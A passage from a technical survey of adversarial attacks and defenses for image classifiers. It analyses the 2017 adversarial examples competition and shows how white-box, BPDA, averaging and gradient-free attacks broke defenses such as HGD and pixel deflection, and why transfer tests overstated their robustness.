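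Defenders quickly built on the network. Goodfellow (2017), one of the organizers, said in a talk that all top ten entries in the third development round used some form of ensemble adversarial training. Attackers also downloaded the network. The winning untargeted attack, an iterative method with momentum, computed its gradients on eight networks, including this one. Preferred Networks also used it, and it was one of only three networks in toshi-k's attack. In the final round, the baseline's average accuracy was 77.3% and its worst-case accuracy was 1.9%.

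The 18-point fall may not be due only to the publication of the weights, because other things changed between the rounds. The final used different photographs and had 107 defenses instead of 70, and the attacks had improved from round to round. Better attacks alone can lower accuracy this much. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, report a new black-box attack that lowered the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet from 66.6% to 47.1%. Neither paper gives the baseline's worst-case accuracy for the first round, so we don't know how far it fell.

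Kurakin and colleagues' report includes experiments by two entrants that avoid most of these problems. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose entry "erko" came fourth among the defenses, used the contest's development images and a single attack method at ε = 16, and varied the networks on which the attack was computed. The attack fooled the baseline on 23.8% of the images when computed on seven ordinary networks, and on 94.4% when computed on four adversarially trained networks, one of which was the baseline itself. Some of that increase may come from the other three networks, which were trained similarly to the baseline, so attacks computed on them alone might transfer well to it.

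Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, instead compared the results of one attack on several targets. The attack used the baseline's weights and fooled it on 87.4% of images. It fooled two other ensemble adversarially trained networks, whose weights it did not use, on 62.8% and 58.1%. The baseline had been the most robust of the three in the transfer tests that Tramèr and colleagues ran before the release. I trust these two comparisons more than the drop between rounds, and both suggest that access to the weights made a large difference.

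Berdibekov also tried a simple defense, a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block. Adding the filter to the baseline cut the attack's success rate from 94.4% of images to 30.6%. The attacker was oblivious, in this report's terms, because the attack had been computed without the filter. Berdibekov points out that this is "not exactly a white-box attack".

This helps to explain the final scores. The runner-up, iyswim, put random resizing and padding in front of the published baseline and scored 92.4%, where the baseline alone scored 77.3%. Rafael Moraes put a random perturbation in front of the same network, which raised its worst-case accuracy from 1.9% to 53.6%. Tramèr and colleagues emphasize that some of the attacks used the network's weights, but the attackers did not know what the defenders had put in front of it. The 53.6% is therefore a worst case only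 over attacks that were not designed against Moraes's full defense.

HGD was in a similar position because attackers could download the two adversarially trained classifiers inside it but not its denoisers. Its winning score of 95.3% happens to match the baseline's score in the first round, when attackers did not have the baseline's weights either. If HGD's team had published the denoisers in August, attackers could have computed gradients through them. The baseline's history suggests that this would have lowered HGD's October score, but the contest did not test it.

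### What the organizers concluded

Kurakin and colleagues argue that testing a defense only against attacks its designers prepared is not enough, because a new attack may work in a way the designers did not expect. A contest gives independent teams an incentive to find such attacks. Kurakin and colleagues think this simulates real security much better than a designer's own evaluation does, though it is "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof".

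They also read the results cautiously, taking the gap between average and worst-case accuracy as a possible sign that a model can do well against most attacks and still be vulnerable to an adversary who finds the right one. Yet they conclude that practical applications may be able to reach a reasonable level of robustness in the black-box case, and they cite HGD's win as a demonstration that denoising can be effective there. That is generous, given HGD's worst-case accuracy of 11.8%. Sharma and colleagues make the narrower claim that the contest showed HGD's robustness to *existing* transfer attacks. Even this holds only on average, since one of the attacks entered in the contest nearly defeated HGD.

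Alexey Kurakin, the lead organizer in 2017, also helped plan a successor with different rules. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for the new contest, describes resisting the unspecific transfer attacks of 2017 as "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for a particular model. The new contest let an attack query its target up to 1,000 times per image and see the chosen label. For each image, the organizers would take the size of the smallest successful change found by any of the top five attacks, and score the defense by the median of these sizes. The rules also required defenses to give the same answer every time they saw the same image, which would have ruled out randomized defenses like those of iyswim and Moraes.

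### Scoring by the worst attack on each image

Another contest in 2018, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), kept the ban on queries but dropped the averaging. A defense earned credit for an image only if it classified every attacker's version of that image correctly:

$$\text{all-or-nothing}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in A}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

The all-or-nothing score measures accuracy against an attacker who tries every available attack on each image and needs only one to work. It can never exceed worst-case accuracy, and it can be much lower. If one attack fools a defense on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, its worst-case accuracy is 50% but its all-or-nothing score is zero. HGD's all-or-nothing score in the 2017 final could not have been higher than 11.8%.

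The 2018 contest also fixed the perturbation limit at 32, twice the highest limit used in 2017, and entrants could study the code of the earlier submissions. The entry from Xie and colleagues won the defense track with a score of 50.6% against 48 attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other defense scored below 10%.

Xie and colleagues also rescored HGD's 2017 entry under the new rule, using five of the best 2017 attacks on ImageNet photographs at ε = 32. It scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two attacks that hurt it most. HGD's designers had trained its denoisers at ε = 16, so the larger budget made this test harder than the one they had prepared for. But an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with no denoising, also trained at ε = 16, scored 43.1% against the same five attacks.

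A single attack fooled the HGD entry on all 1,000 development images from 2017, so the all-or-nothing rule was not the main reason for HGD's collapse. Sharma and colleagues won the untargeted attack track in 2018 with this attack. They trained a network to produce adversarial images at ε = 16, then doubled the size of its changes to each image.

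## How did white-box attacks break these defenses?

Attackers in the 2017 contest could not compute gradients through HGD's denoisers because they did not have access to the denoisers. Liao and colleagues then released HGD's code and trained networks, and Prakash and colleagues did the same for pixel deflection. Athalye and Carlini used these releases to attack both complete defenses. They chose the white-box setting because they consider security against oblivious attackers useless in practice. They used only existing methods. Ordinary PGD was enough to break HGD, while pixel deflection also required a way around a step that seemed to have no usable gradient.

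### Differentiating through the denoiser

Call HGD's denoiser D and the classifier f. The defended model is then f(D(x)), and the chain rule gives the gradient of its loss:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = J_D(x)^{\top}\ \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = D(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the gradient that an attacker would compute for the classifier alone, but evaluated at the denoised image D(x) instead of at x. J_D(x) is the denoiser's Jacobian matrix, which records how much each output pixel value changes when each input pixel value changes. For a 299 by 299 color image it has about 72 billion entries, but the attack doesn't need to construct the full matrix. Deep learning software computes the product by passing the gradient backward through one layer at a time. HGD's own training used the same procedure, and the attack only has to continue it to the input pixels.

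An oblivious attacker leaves out J_D, so may use the budget on changes that the denoiser will remove. If the denoiser completely cancels a small change u, then J_D u = 0 and the full gradient has no component along u. PGD on the whole model therefore favors changes that survive the denoiser. It can also exploit changes that the denoiser enlarges, because the budget limits the difference between x′ and x but not the difference between D(x′) and D(x). This may have helped against HGD, which tends to increase pixel noise.

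The attack is ordinary PGD with f(D(x)) in place of the bare classifier. Athalye and Carlini ran it on ImageNet photographs at ε = 4, and the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The targeted version, which aimed for a randomly chosen class, succeeded 100% of the time. This result is more impressive because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the classifier label a German shepherd as a Doberman, which may not be a meaningful error.

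Uesato and colleagues had already broken HGD the same way with half the perturbation budget. They first repeated the kind of test HGD's designers had used, computing the attack on the classifier without the denoiser. At ε = 2, HGD kept 75% accuracy. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy was 0%. They used 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and at most 100 steps. Their attack minimized the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, instead of maximizing the usual classification loss. An image is misclassified once its margin is negative.

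Uesato and colleagues note an earlier case from 2014, in which Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier. The autoencoder protected the classifier from an attacker unaware of the defense, but the two networks together were more vulnerable to a white-box attacker than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite Gu and Rigazio's paper as the first to propose a denoising autoencoder as a defense.

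### A stand-in for the missing gradient

Prakash and colleagues made their defense non-differentiable to stop gradient-based attacks. Guo and colleagues had the same aim for their image transformations, and they expected a median filter to be a weak defense because an attacker can pass gradients through it. The same reasoning applies to HGD.

Bit-depth reduction, the simplest of Guo and colleagues' transformations to analyze, rounds every color value to one of eight levels. The levels are about 36 steps apart, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value. The derivative of the rounding is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by zero. The resulting gradient gives PGD no direction in which to change the image, even though adversarial images may be close by.

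Athalye and colleagues got around this with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let g be the troublesome preprocessing step. The attacker runs the real g on the way forward, so the classifier sees exactly what it would see in use. On the way back, the attacker pretends that g did nothing:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

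In this form, BPDA replaces the Jacobian of g in the chain rule above with the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable because g(x) is close to x. A defender can't easily make them very different, since an ordinary classifier has to recognize the processed image. If the identity is a poor match for g, the attacker can use any other differentiable function that resembles g.

BPDA has to use the real g in the forward pass and the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out.

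Pixel deflection suits this method well because it replaces at most 100 of an image's tens of thousands of pixels. For the replacement step, the identity gives the wrong derivative only at the pixels that the defense overwrites or copies from, which make up less than 1% of the image.

Pixel deflection is almost entirely differentiable once the random draws are fixed, so the remaining obstacle is the randomness. Copying a pixel is a linear operation, so if the source pixel becomes one step brighter, the copy does too. The output can jump when the activation map changes whether the defense replaces a pixel, but small changes to the image rarely cause this. The wavelet smoothing is also differentiable except exactly at its threshold.

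With BPDA, Athalye and Carlini reduced pixel deflection's accuracy to 0% at ε = 4, and their targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time. They counted a success only if the defended classifier gave the target class in at least nine of ten runs, each with new random draws. An image that reached the target class on 80% of runs would pass this test only about 38% of the time. An image that passes would also defeat the majority vote over ten runs that Prakash and colleagues used to improve their results.

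### Averaging over random choices

A randomized defense gives the attacker a different gradient on every run. A step that helps against one set of draws may do nothing against the next. The attacker can't predict the draws, but can use their distribution to aim for an image that works on average. If t is a random transformation drawn from the distribution T, then

$$\nabla_x\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

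In expectation over transformation, the attacker draws k transformations, computes a gradient through each and takes a step along the average. Athalye and colleagues found that only ten draws per step gave useful gradients against another defense, which randomly disables parts of the network. If the transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to compute each gradient.

The random resizing and padding defense of Xie, Zhang and colleagues shows why it matters whether an attack draws new random patterns or reuses fixed ones. The defense enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 by 331, then pads it with zeros to fill a 331-by-331 frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The designers' strongest attacker knew about the defense and optimized the image against 21 fixed patterns at once. They ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible"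 and added that it might not converge.

In their own tests of the Carlini–Wagner method against Inception v3, the classifier was right only 0.6% of the time on the 21 patterns the attacker had prepared for, but 62.9% of the time on newly drawn patterns. The attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns.

More data usually reduces overfitting, and here the attacker can generate as much as needed. Uesato and colleagues drew a new pattern for each step and followed the exact gradient for that pattern. This avoids processing all 12,528 patterns at every step, just as training a network in batches avoids processing all of ImageNet before each update. At ε = 2, they measured 36% accuracy under the designers' 21-pattern attack and 1% under their own. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea at ε = 8 on a classifier for which the designers' lowest accuracy figure was 32.8%. They reduced accuracy to 0%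 and reached the target class every time, even when they required the attack to succeed in ten runs out of ten.

These results are for random resizing in front of an ordinary classifier. The entry that came second in the 2017 contest put it in front of the adversarially trained baseline. In the designers' tests, that combination kept 86.1% accuracy against the 21-pattern Carlini–Wagner attack. But the baseline was not strong against white-box attacks either. Guo and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network that Tramèr and colleagues had released, using a ten-step iterative attack on its own gradients, and cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 5.1%. The combination would probably have done better than random resizing alone, but it seems unlikely to have been very robust to white-box attacks.

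### Input transformations, and a search without gradients

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations: bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, averaging over random crops, total variation minimization, and image quilting. They preferred the last two. Total variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, taken from a database of one million.

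Besides their "gray-box" tests, in which the attacker did not know about the defense, they ran black-box tests. For these, they retrained the classifier on transformed images and attacked it with images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. Their best combination kept about 71% accuracy against each of four attacks, compared with 75% on clean images. They left for future work attacks designed to circumvent the transformations.

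In their white-box attacks, Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over the random crops, used BPDA with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and combined both techniques for total variation minimization and quilting. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of these defenses, with a 100% targeted success rate.

This works for quilting even though none of the attacker's own pixels reach the classifier. The defense chooses each clean patch for its resemblance to the corresponding part of the attacked image, so the attacker can influence which patches it picks, and the output still roughly follows the input. In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues report, from correspondence with the designers, that quilting may resist attacks better if the attacker doesn't know the exact procedure.

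For JPEG compression, Uesato and colleagues did without analytic gradients altogether. They used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a gradient by trying small random changes. If M(x) is the margin defined earlier, each vᵢ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and δ is a small number, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M(x + \delta v_i) - M(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\ v_i$$

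Each term measures whether the margin rises or falls along one random direction. With enough directions, the average approximates the gradient, and the attack steps the opposite way to lower the margin. This works whether or not JPEG is differentiable, because the attacker only compares outputs at points a finite distance apart.

At ε = 2, the JPEG-defended classifier kept 15% accuracy against PGD computed on the undefended classifier and 0% against SPSA. JPEG is one of the weaker transformations, and its accuracy was already low under PGD. Uesato and colleagues chose it as an especially clear example and expected the same argument to apply to the other transformations.

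SPSA needs only the model's scores, so a query attacker could run it too, but it takes many model evaluations. The attack used 8,192 random directions per step, so running all 100 steps would take at least 800,000 evaluations for one image.

The table collects these results. The "weaker attack" column gives accuracy in the designers' own tests or in a repetition of them.

| Defense | Budget of the stronger attack | Source of the attack direction | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
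|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 2 | exact gradient of the whole model | 75% | 0% |
| HGD | 4 | exact gradient of the whole model | 75.2% | 0% |
| Pixel deflection | 4 | BPDA | 79.9–92.7% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | exact gradients over random patterns | 36% | 1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 8 | exact gradients over random patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 2 | gradient-free search (SPSA) | 15% | 0% |
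| Strongest input transformations | 0.01, normalized ℓ2 | BPDA and averaging | over 60% | 0% |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, including random resizing and the input transformations. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design makes its gradients missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. HGD had a usable gradient, so it doesn't belong in this category, but its designers had not used that gradient to attack it.

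These techniques do not defeat every classifier. The other two ICLR defenses both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one below the accuracy its designers had claimed. When Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the network kept 51% accuracy at ε = 8, slightly more than the 47% it kept against PGD.

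### Could the budgets explain the difference?

Some of these attacks used a different norm or budget from the designers' tests, which could account for part of the drop in accuracy. For HGD, it accounts for none of the drop. Liao and colleagues used the same kind of per-pixel limit as the attacks, and one of their two test budgets was also 4. Athalye and Carlini describe their budget of 4 as stricter than those in the original papers, but for HGD it equals the smaller of the two, which makes the results easier to compare. Uesato and colleagues used a budget of 2, which is stricter than both.

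The comparisons for random resizing and JPEG at ε = 2 are also straightforward, because Uesato and colleagues ran both the weaker and the stronger attack at that budget. The accuracy they measured for random resizing under the weaker attack differs slightly from the figure reported by its designers, Xie, Zhang and colleagues, because they chose photographs at random, whereas the designers used only photographs that their networks already classified correctly.

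To attack the input transformations, Athalye and colleagues used the designers' ℓ2 measure and the smallest perturbation budget the designers had considered. They give the budget's root-mean-square size as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Only 0.005 fits the budget's normalized value of 0.01, and it corresponds to an average change of slightly more than one step out of 255.

Pixel deflection is harder to compare because the "normalized" perturbation limits of Prakash and colleagues can be read in two ways. The attack that broke it changed each image value by at most 4 steps, a root-mean-square change of at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Prakash and colleagues meant that scale, this attack was smaller than any of the six in their main table, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. If they divided by the size of the image, as Guo and colleagues did, a 4-step change would be between 0.03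 and 0.04, more than the 0.02 they allowed DeepFool, JSMA and L-BFGS.

Even on the second reading, the budget can't explain accuracy falling to 0%. Prakash and colleagues also ran larger attacks, and in one run pixel deflection kept 82.4% accuracy against DeepFool at 0.08 and 62.5% against IGSM at 0.09. Those budgets are at least twice Athalye and Carlini's on either reading, but the attackers did not know about the defense.

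## Why did transfer tests make the defenses look secure?

When Uesato and colleagues tested HGD at ε = 2, its accuracy was 75% under a transfer attack from the bare classifier and 0% under a white-box attack. Every photograph therefore had an adversarial version within the budget, but the transfer attack failed to find one for three quarters of the photographs. They call the share that an attack misses *obscurity*.

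### Measured risk and true risk

The true adversarial risk of a defended model is its average loss when the attacker always finds the worst image that the budget allows:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'), y\big)\right]$$

Here h_θ is the defended model and ℓ is the loss on one image. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because it would mean searching every image within the budget. A test instead uses a particular attack A, which turns each photograph x into one altered image A(x):

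$$\hat{L}(\theta, A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(h_\theta(A(x)), y\big)\right]$$

Obscurity is the difference between the two:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, A) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, A)$$

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. A(x) lies within the budget, so its loss can't exceed that of the worst image there, and the measured error is never higher than the true one. Averaging over many weak attacks, as the 2017 contest did, doesn't remove this bias. HGD's measured error was 25% under the transfer test and its true error was 100%, so its obscurity to that test was 75 percentage points. Its obscurity to PGD on the whole model was zero. Obscurity depends on both the defense and the attack, and HGD's was large only because of the choice of attack.

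Testing on more photographs would not have helped. In ordinary machine learning, the error on fresh images is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, and it becomes more precise as the test set grows. Liao and colleagues tested HGD on 10,000 photographs, enough to measure accuracy under a given attack to within about one percentage point. But they were measuring L̂, which can be far from L even when it is precise.

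Running a transfer attack for longer doesn't reliably help either. A white-box attacker searches the defended model, so extra steps and restarts can increase the number of errors found but never reduce it, as long as the attacker keeps the best image so far. A transfer attacker searches the surrogate instead. Once the attacker has found the surrogate's worst image, more searching won't improve it, and that image may be harmless to the target. Uesato and colleagues write that a transfer attack can fail this way "even in the limit", unless something guarantees that the two models are similar. They add that a model with no real robustness can score anything from zero to its clean accuracy under a transfer attack.

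### An example with three inputs

A small linear model shows how this can happen. The undefended classifier gives the inputs (a, b, c) a score of 2a + 2b, and a positive score is correct. A denoiser in front of it replaces a with a − 2b + 1.5c, so the defended score is

$$2(a - 2b + 1.5c) + 2b = 2a - 2b + 3c$$

At the clean point (0.02, 0.03, 0.04), the denoiser leaves *a* unchanged and both scores are 0.10. The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.05.

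FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear score. It moves each input that has a nonzero weight by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score, and leaves inputs with zero weight unchanged. The table shows the results when the attacker computes the attack on different models.

| Model used for the attack | Its weights | Change to (a, b, c) | Undefended score | Defended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
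| No attack | – | (0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Undefended classifier | (2, 2, 0) | (−0.05, −0.05, 0) | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Defended model (white-box) | (2, −2, 3) | (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05) | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Attacker's own defended surrogate | (2, −1, 2) | (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05) | 0.10 | −0.25 |

In the transfer test, the denoiser looks perfect. The attack lowers a to −0.03 and b to −0.02, the denoiser turns a into 0.07, and the score returns to exactly 0.10. More attack steps would not help, because the undefended score is already as low as the budget allows. The attack also does not change c, which the undefended classifier ignores but which has the largest weight in the defended model.

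The white-box attack raises b and lowers c, and the denoiser then lowers a from −0.03 to −0.205, which makes the attack more damaging. The defended model is weaker than the undefended classifier, because a budget of about 0.014 brings its score to zero, compared with 0.025 for the undefended one.

The last row shows a black-box attack. The attacker has never seen the defended model, but has trained another one by the same method and got weights of (2, −1, 2). Two of the three weights are wrong, but all three signs are right. FGSM uses only the signs, so this attacker finds the same change as the white-box attacker.

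Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a more general rule. They assume that the loss is roughly linear within the budget, and in the simplest case they limit the ℓ2 size of the change to ε. If ĝ is the surrogate's gradient and g is the target's, a transferred attack raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

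where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂, so the transferred attack achieves a fraction cos φ of the possible damage. In the example, cos φ is 0 for the undefended classifier and 0.97 for the attacker's defended surrogate. Demontis and colleagues also found in experiments that surrogates whose gradients were better aligned with the target's produced more successful attacks. The formula is only approximate for deep networks, whose loss can curve sharply within the budget.

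### Surrogates without the defense

The original tests of HGD and pixel deflection used only attacks computed on networks without the defense, as in the second row of the table. The two HGD tests at ε = 2 are the clearest evidence that this mattered, because they differed mainly in whether the attacker's gradient passed through the denoiser.

That comparison also gave the stronger attacker the denoiser's parameters. An attack on another defense, MagNet, shows how much an attacker can do without the defense's parameters. MagNet's detectors reject images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and its reformer, also an autoencoder, cleans the rest. Its designers claimed security against an attacker who knows about the defense and has the classifier's parameters but not the autoencoders'. The defender trains several reformers and picks one at random to make their parameters harder to learn.

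Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders, none of them among the defender's 16. They searched for images that would get past all 32 and make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, then sent these images to the real defense. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for the classifier alone. Keeping the autoencoders secret therefore made the required changes at most 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Some of that increase would probably have been necessary even if the attacker had known the real parameters.

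This transfer attack almost always succeeded, which shows that a defense can resist adversarial examples made on an undefended network but fail against ones made on a copy of itself. Mądry and colleagues had seen a milder version of this on CIFAR-10, where examples made on a surrogate with the same defensive training lowered accuracy much more than examples made on an ordinary one. Because the images here were small and the attacker had the real classifier, we can't infer how well an attacker's own denoiser would have worked against HGD on ImageNet.

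Another defense, PixelDefend, shows that a transfer test can mislead even when it is the strongest test available to the designers. PixelDefend changes an image to make it more probable under a generative model of natural images. This takes many small optimization steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing on its way back through them. White-box gradient attacks therefore did badly, and the most damaging attack in the original paper was FGSM transferred from the undefended network. Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and measured 75% accuracy. Their gradient-free attack, SPSA, reduced it to 10%. The transfer test had looked like a check on the vanishing gradients, but it overstated the defense's worst-case accuracy by at least 65 percentage points.

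A preprocessing step can make a large difference to transfer attacks even when the classifier behind it is the same. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is because defended models rely on different parts of the picture from ordinary models. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced each model's decision were similar for three ordinary networks but looked different for HGD and three other defenses. An attack fitted to the regions that matter to an ordinary network may therefore miss the ones that matter to a defended model. The heat maps are only illustrations, but they are consistent with the attack results. FGSM images computed on four ordinary networks together, at ε = 16, fooled HGD's contest entry only 4.9% of the time.

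A missing defense can't be the whole explanation, however, because a later attack fooled HGD on most images using the same four undefended networks.

### Attacks that fit the surrogate badly or too well

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe two ways an attack can go wrong. FGSM treats the loss as linear over the whole perturbation budget, which is often false for large changes, so it "underfits" even the surrogate. The iterative version follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and can "overfit", producing an image that exploits peculiarities of that one network. Their momentum attack keeps a decaying sum of gradients and steps along the sign of that sum, which makes it less likely to follow every local bump in the loss.

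The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded when it was computed on Inception v3. The last column shows results for the network that Tramèr and colleagues hardened for the 2017 contest.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Hardened Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
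| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

The iterative attack had a perfect success rate on its own surrogate and the lowest of the three attacks on every other model. In the full results, which cover four surrogates and 24 combinations of surrogate and target, plain FGSM transferred better than the iterative attack in 22 combinations, and the momentum attack beat both in all 24. Dong and colleagues also found that the iterative attack transferred less well as they gave it more steps, so running it for longer can make a transfer test weaker.

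HGD's designers followed normal practice in using FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had concluded that one-step attacks such as FGSM were the best choice for black-box attacks because they transferred better than iterative ones. But FGSM gave a weak test. At ε = 4, HGD's "black-box" images, computed on Inception v4, reduced the accuracy of the undefended Inception v3 only from 76.7% to 61.2%. Most of these images failed to fool Inception v3 even without a defense, so HGD's 75.1% accuracy on them is less impressive than it looks.

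The momentum attack transfers much better between the same two networks. When Dong and colleagues computed it on Inception v4, it fooled the undefended Inception v3 on 65.6% of images, compared with 32.7% for FGSM and 35.8% for the iterative attack. Five of HGD's six designers also helped write the momentum paper, yet the experiments in the HGD paper use only FGSM and its plain iterative version. Their contest entry did face the momentum attack, which won the untargeted attack track.

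Four of the six attacks used to test pixel deflection either looked for the smallest change that fooled the surrogate or stopped at the first success. Demontis and colleagues point out that images made this way transfer worse than images that use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in a wrong answer.

The results of Prakash and colleagues fit this explanation well. Of their six attacks, Carlini–Wagner reduced accuracy the most without the defense, to 4.8%, and the least with it, to 98.0%. FGSM was much weaker against the undefended classifier, leaving 20.0% accuracy, but it reduced the defended classifier's accuracy the most, to 81.5%. The attacks used somewhat different budgets, so the comparison is rough. Still, a reader who judged the attacks by their damage to the undefended classifier would have wrongly picked Carlini–Wagner as the hardest test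 of the defense. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting that pushes an image further past the decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner used it against MagNet to make their images more likely to transfer.

### Testing on the attacks used in training

Training can also fit a defense to particular attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an Inception v3 network on images from a one-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At ε = 16, the training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% against that attack, but only from 0.7% to 1.5% against its iterative version. Both tests were white-box, so the difference came from the attack method, not the attacker's knowledge.

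They also found that a network trained and tested with FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a one-step change is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label.

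The label-guided version of HGD was also more accurate on some attacked images than on clean ones. Label leaking may explain this, but Liao and colleagues knew about the effect and recommended using the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. Even HGD's "black-box" test used the attack methods from its training and changed only the surrogate, which is a broader problem and harder to dismiss.

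Tramèr and colleagues prove a theorem that, stated informally, limits a model's error on a future black-box attack if the model is robust to the transferred attacks used in its training and the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the old ones.

The formal version treats each attack as a source of data. Let 𝒜₁, …, 𝒜ₖ be the distributions of images produced by the training attacks, and 𝒜\* the distribution produced by the future attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the family 𝓗 satisfies

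$$\left|\hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) - R(h, \mathcal{A}^{*})\right| \le \text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^{*}) + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

On the left, R̂ is the average loss on N training images and R is the expected loss under the new attack. R_N measures how flexible the family of models is, and it shrinks toward zero as N grows, as does the last term. The discrepancy does not:

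$$\text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^{*}) = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_k}{k}, \qquad d_i = \sup_{h,\, h'} \left|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[h = h'] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^{*}}[h = h']\right|$$

The term dᵢ is the largest change in how often any two models in the family agree, going from training attack i to the new attack. The discrepancy is the average of the dᵢ values. If two models nearly always agree on the old images but rarely agree on the new ones, the discrepancy is large and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

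HGD's results show how large the discrepancy can be. At ε = 2, HGD and an imaginary classifier that labels every image correctly would agree on 75% of the transferred images and on none of the white-box images. If the family contains both models, the discrepancy between the two attacks is at least 0.75. The theorem therefore allows the 75-point increase in error that HGD showed between the transferred and white-box images.

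The theorem gives some support to transfer tests. For simplicity, its proof assumes that the model trains only on images computed on other, fixed networks. HGD was trained this way, and its "black-box" test used familiar methods on a new but similar network, so good results on that test were to be expected. But nobody can measure the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet, and some later transfer attacks were much stronger.

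### A weak white-box test misleads too

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's network seemed safe against black-box attacks. It resisted one-step attacks even when the attacker had its parameters. Iterative attacks could defeat it, but they transferred poorly between models, so a black-box attacker seemed unlikely to succeed with them.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this reasoning with 20 attacks transferred from other networks. The table gives error rates at ε = 16 for this network and for an ordinary Inception v3.

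| Network | Clean images | One-step white-box | Worst transferred attack | Two-step white-box | One-step white-box after a random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Trained on one-step attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 58.3% | 64.8% |

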